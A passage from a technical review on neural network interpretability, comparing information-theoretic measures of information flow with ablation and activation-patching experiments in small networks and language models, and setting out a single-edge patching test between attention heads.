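where X(V) is the neuron's activation and V′ can be any set of neurons in the same layer. Taking the maximum ensures that a neuron counts even if its information about M appears only in combination with others, as with XOR. To get the flow on a connection, they multiply the neuron's flow by the absolute value of the connection's weight. Unlike transfer entropy, the measure has no target component. It quantifies what a neuron's activation reveals about the message, whether or not the next neuron responds to it.

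In one study, researchers trained 100 networks with three hidden neurons on artificial data and pruned one connection at a time. Pruning a connection tended to affect accuracy more if the connection carried more information about the label. It tended to affect bias more if the connection carried more information about a protected attribute, a trait such as sex that should not affect the decision. A straight line did not explain much of the variation in these effects. The relationship was stronger for a network of the same size that predicted income from census data.

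The scores were still useful for choosing what to prune. On the artificial data, gradually weakening the neurons or connections with the highest ratio of bias flow to accuracy flow reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by only 2.

The relationship was very weak in a larger network with five hidden layers of six neurons, trained on images of handwritten digits. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that pruning a single connection has little effect in a network of that size. This result is discouraging for language models, which are far larger.

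Some of the agreement in the small networks may have come from the weights, because each connection's score includes its weight, and pruning a large weight tends to change the output more than pruning a small one. Comparing these scores with a ranking by weight alone would show how much the recordings add to the prediction.

Venkatesh and colleagues also explain why agreement with interventions is never guaranteed. A neuron can carry a lot of information about M, but removing it changes nothing if all its outgoing weights are zero. A neuron that carries no information about M can still determine whether M reaches the output.

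### Relay information and knock-outs

*Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (Hintze and Adami, 2023) reports closer agreement using groups of neurons. Its networks classify handwritten digits through one hidden layer of 20 neurons. A group's relay information is the information shared by the correct label, the network's output and the group, given the states of the other hidden neurons.

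As a control, they trained ten tiny networks with two hidden neurons each, one network per digit, and joined them into a single network. They therefore knew which pair of neurons handled each digit, and relay information correctly identified these pairs. They then knocked out groups of neurons by setting their activations to zero.

Relay information explained at least 75 per cent of the variance in the knock-out effect in the joined network, and at least 45 per cent in an ordinary network trained on all ten digits. The regression also included group size, because larger groups carry more information and removing them does more damage. Hintze and Adami attribute the weaker fit in the ordinary network to information spread over many neurons.

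The measure had advantages that transfer entropy between two components lacks. It includes the network's output, where Hintze and Adami also measured the damage. These networks have no residual stream, so all information has to pass through the one hidden layer. The study supports the idea that information shared with the output predicts damage to the output, but it doesn't test whether one component passes information to another.

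### Co-activation and ablation in language models

In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) used ablation to test a statistical grouping of attention heads in three language models. Xu measured how sharply each head focused by its largest attention weight on each of 2,000 texts, and recorded the head's state as above or below its own median. Xu then fit a logistic regression to predict each head's state from the states of all the others, and grouped the strongly coupled heads. Ablating the group should do more damage than ablating random groups of the same size.

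This tests co-activation rather than transfer entropy, because the couplings have no direction. They are closer to partial correlations for binary data, controlling for every other head. The controls include heads in later layers, so a coupling can arise from conditioning on a collider.

Groups passed the test in both dense models, which use all their weights on every token. On natural text, ablating ten heads in OLMo 1B cut accuracy from 27.8 to 10.4 per cent and raised the loss by 1.44, while ablating random groups slightly lowered the loss. The damage was 36 standard deviations from the random average, but Xu cautions that this figure is so large partly because the five random groups gave nearly identical results.

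In Pythia 1B, ablating nine heads cut accuracy from 27.9 to 21.1 per cent but raised the loss by only 0.05. Pythia and OLMo also passed the test on artificial repeated sequences, but Xu calls Pythia's result weak, and OLMo's is hard to interpret because the model got only 1 per cent of the answers right before the ablation.

The third model, OLMoE-1B-7B, is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. On natural text, its co-activation groups were unrelated to known types of head. Xu then split the texts into four sets by the route they took through the experts. In one set, the groups matched the known types 3.05 standard deviations better than groups from random splits did. But ablating the chosen group of 22 heads lowered the loss by 0.65 on those texts and by 1.25 on the others. Ablating random groups lowered it by 0.08 and 0.20, respectively.

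Xu counts this as a failure because removing a useful circuit should make predictions worse. That conclusion depends on the loss. On the texts where Xu found the group, ablation also reduced the correct token's logit (its raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities) by 1.52. Xu also calls this the wrong direction, but under the paper's own criteria a lower logit counts as damage.

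A logit on its own is a poor measure of damage, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. In OLMoE, the correct token became more probable on average even though its logit fell, so the competing logits must have fallen further. In Pythia, the correct token's logit fell by 3.00 with almost no change in the loss. Xu infers that later layers reconstructed much of what the ablated heads had supplied, but the ablation could also have produced this pattern by lowering all the logits together. The fall in accuracy is better evidence that the group of heads mattered.

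Xu concludes that co-activation can suggest a circuit but not confirm one. The same caution applies to partial correlation, which starts from similar data. However, the OLMoE result doesn't show that the couplings were false, because heads can influence one another and still make the model's predictions worse.

None of these studies compares transfer entropy or partial correlation with patching for each link in a language model. Barham's dissertation maps transfer entropy in transformers, but its abstract reports no such comparison.

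### Testing a single edge

A researcher can test one direct link by changing the source, blocking every other path and recording what happens at the target. Take the layer 5 head and the layer 9 head that both respond to a repeated name:

1. Run the model on a prompt with a repeated name and save the residual stream just before layer 9, along with the layer 5 head's output.
2. Run it on a matching prompt without the repetition and save the layer 5 head's output again.
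3. Take the stream from the first run, subtract the head's first output and add its second, at every token position.
4. Run the layer 9 head on this edited stream and compare its output with the original.

If s is the stream, x and x̃ are the two outputs of the layer 5 head, and Y(s) is what the layer 9 head computes from the stream, the direct effect is

Y(s − x + x̃) − Y(s)

Layers 6 to 8 keep their values from the first run, so the change cannot travel through them. Letting them respond to the change gives the total effect instead. In the earlier example, X contributed to Y with a weight of 0.4 directly and another 0.4 through Z. Raising X by 1 raises Y by 0.4 if Z is frozen and by 0.8 if Z can respond. In the fork with the same correlations, raising X does not change Y in either case.

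Editing the residual stream only where it feeds the target head's queries, keys or values shows which of these inputs carries the link. Transformers rescale the stream before it enters each head, so the edit can also slightly change the strength of other signals. Holding the scale at its original value prevents this.

For one pair of prompts, this test takes two full runs of GPT-2 small and 9,504 single-head calculations to cover all 9,504 pairs of heads. Observational measures therefore save little computation when looking for direct links between heads in a small model, though they may still be worthwhile for billions of pairs of neurons.

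Running the intervention test and computing both statistics on the same prompts would show how many of the high-scoring links are real. The researcher would have to set a minimum effect size or compare rankings, because almost any edit to the residual stream slightly changes a later head's output.

Interventions can also give a result in bits. Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, set all the neurons in a layer to independent random values and measured the mutual information with the next layer. A shared input feature can't contribute to this score, because the random values don't depend on the input. For a single connection into a neuron with a sigmoid (S-shaped) response, the score rose with the weight up to about 2.7, then fell as the neuron's output saturated, so a larger weight does not always mean a stronger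 influence, even when the measure is interventional. The number of bits depends on how the neurons' values are binned, and the random values include combinations that may never occur on real inputs.

### When an ablation misleads

If ablating a component doesn't change the model's output, that is weak evidence that its high score is wrong, because other components may compensate, as backup heads do. Hintze and Adami found neurons in their ordinary network that relayed information about a digit but were not essential, apparently because other neurons carried the same information. When Venkatesh and colleagues weakened the parts of a network that mattered most for accuracy, accuracy at first held steady while bias rose. They suggest that more biased connections had taken over.

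Tehrani-Saleh and Adami removed gates from their evolved networks one at a time. For about a third of the gates in motion detection, and a fifth in sound localization, removal made no difference to performance. Some of these gates may do nothing and others may have a backup, but removing one gate at a time can't show which.

Even without compensation, the output can stay the same because the model doesn't use Y on those prompts, though X may still pass information to Y. The single-edge test avoids both problems by measuring the change at Y and freezing everything before Y that could compensate. If changing X doesn't change Y across a varied set of prompts, a high-scoring link from X to Y is probably a false edge.

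To test whether X affects Y, the prompts have to include cases where changing X can change Y. Suppose Y outputs 1 if either of two duplicate French-detecting heads is active. On a French prompt, switching off one head changes nothing because the other is still active, but on an English prompt, switching on one head changes Y from 0 to 1. Researchers should therefore patch in both directions. Each head scores zero on these measures when its duplicate is in the control set, even though switching it on can change Y, which counts against reading a zero score as the absence of a link.

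Ablating a neuron can also change a network's output when the neuron transfers no information. Hintze and Adami discuss a neuron that always outputs 1. Because its output never varies, it carries no information about the network's input, and its transfer entropy is correctly zero. Setting the output to 0 still shifts what the next layer receives and may change the network's answer, whereas replacing it with its average would leave the network unchanged. Hintze and Adami add that replacing activations with noise can disturb the output even when the neurons have no function.

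Patching in an activation from another prompt keeps the source within its normal range, but its combination with the rest of the context can still be abnormal. For example, patching an activation from a French prompt into an English one may push the target into a state that it never reaches in normal use. An effect that appears only with such combinations shows that the target can respond to the source, but not that it does so on ordinary text. Swapping activations between prompts that differ as little as possible reduces this risk. An effect that persists across many such pairs is strong evidence of a link, even if its transfer entropy or partial correlation is close to zero.
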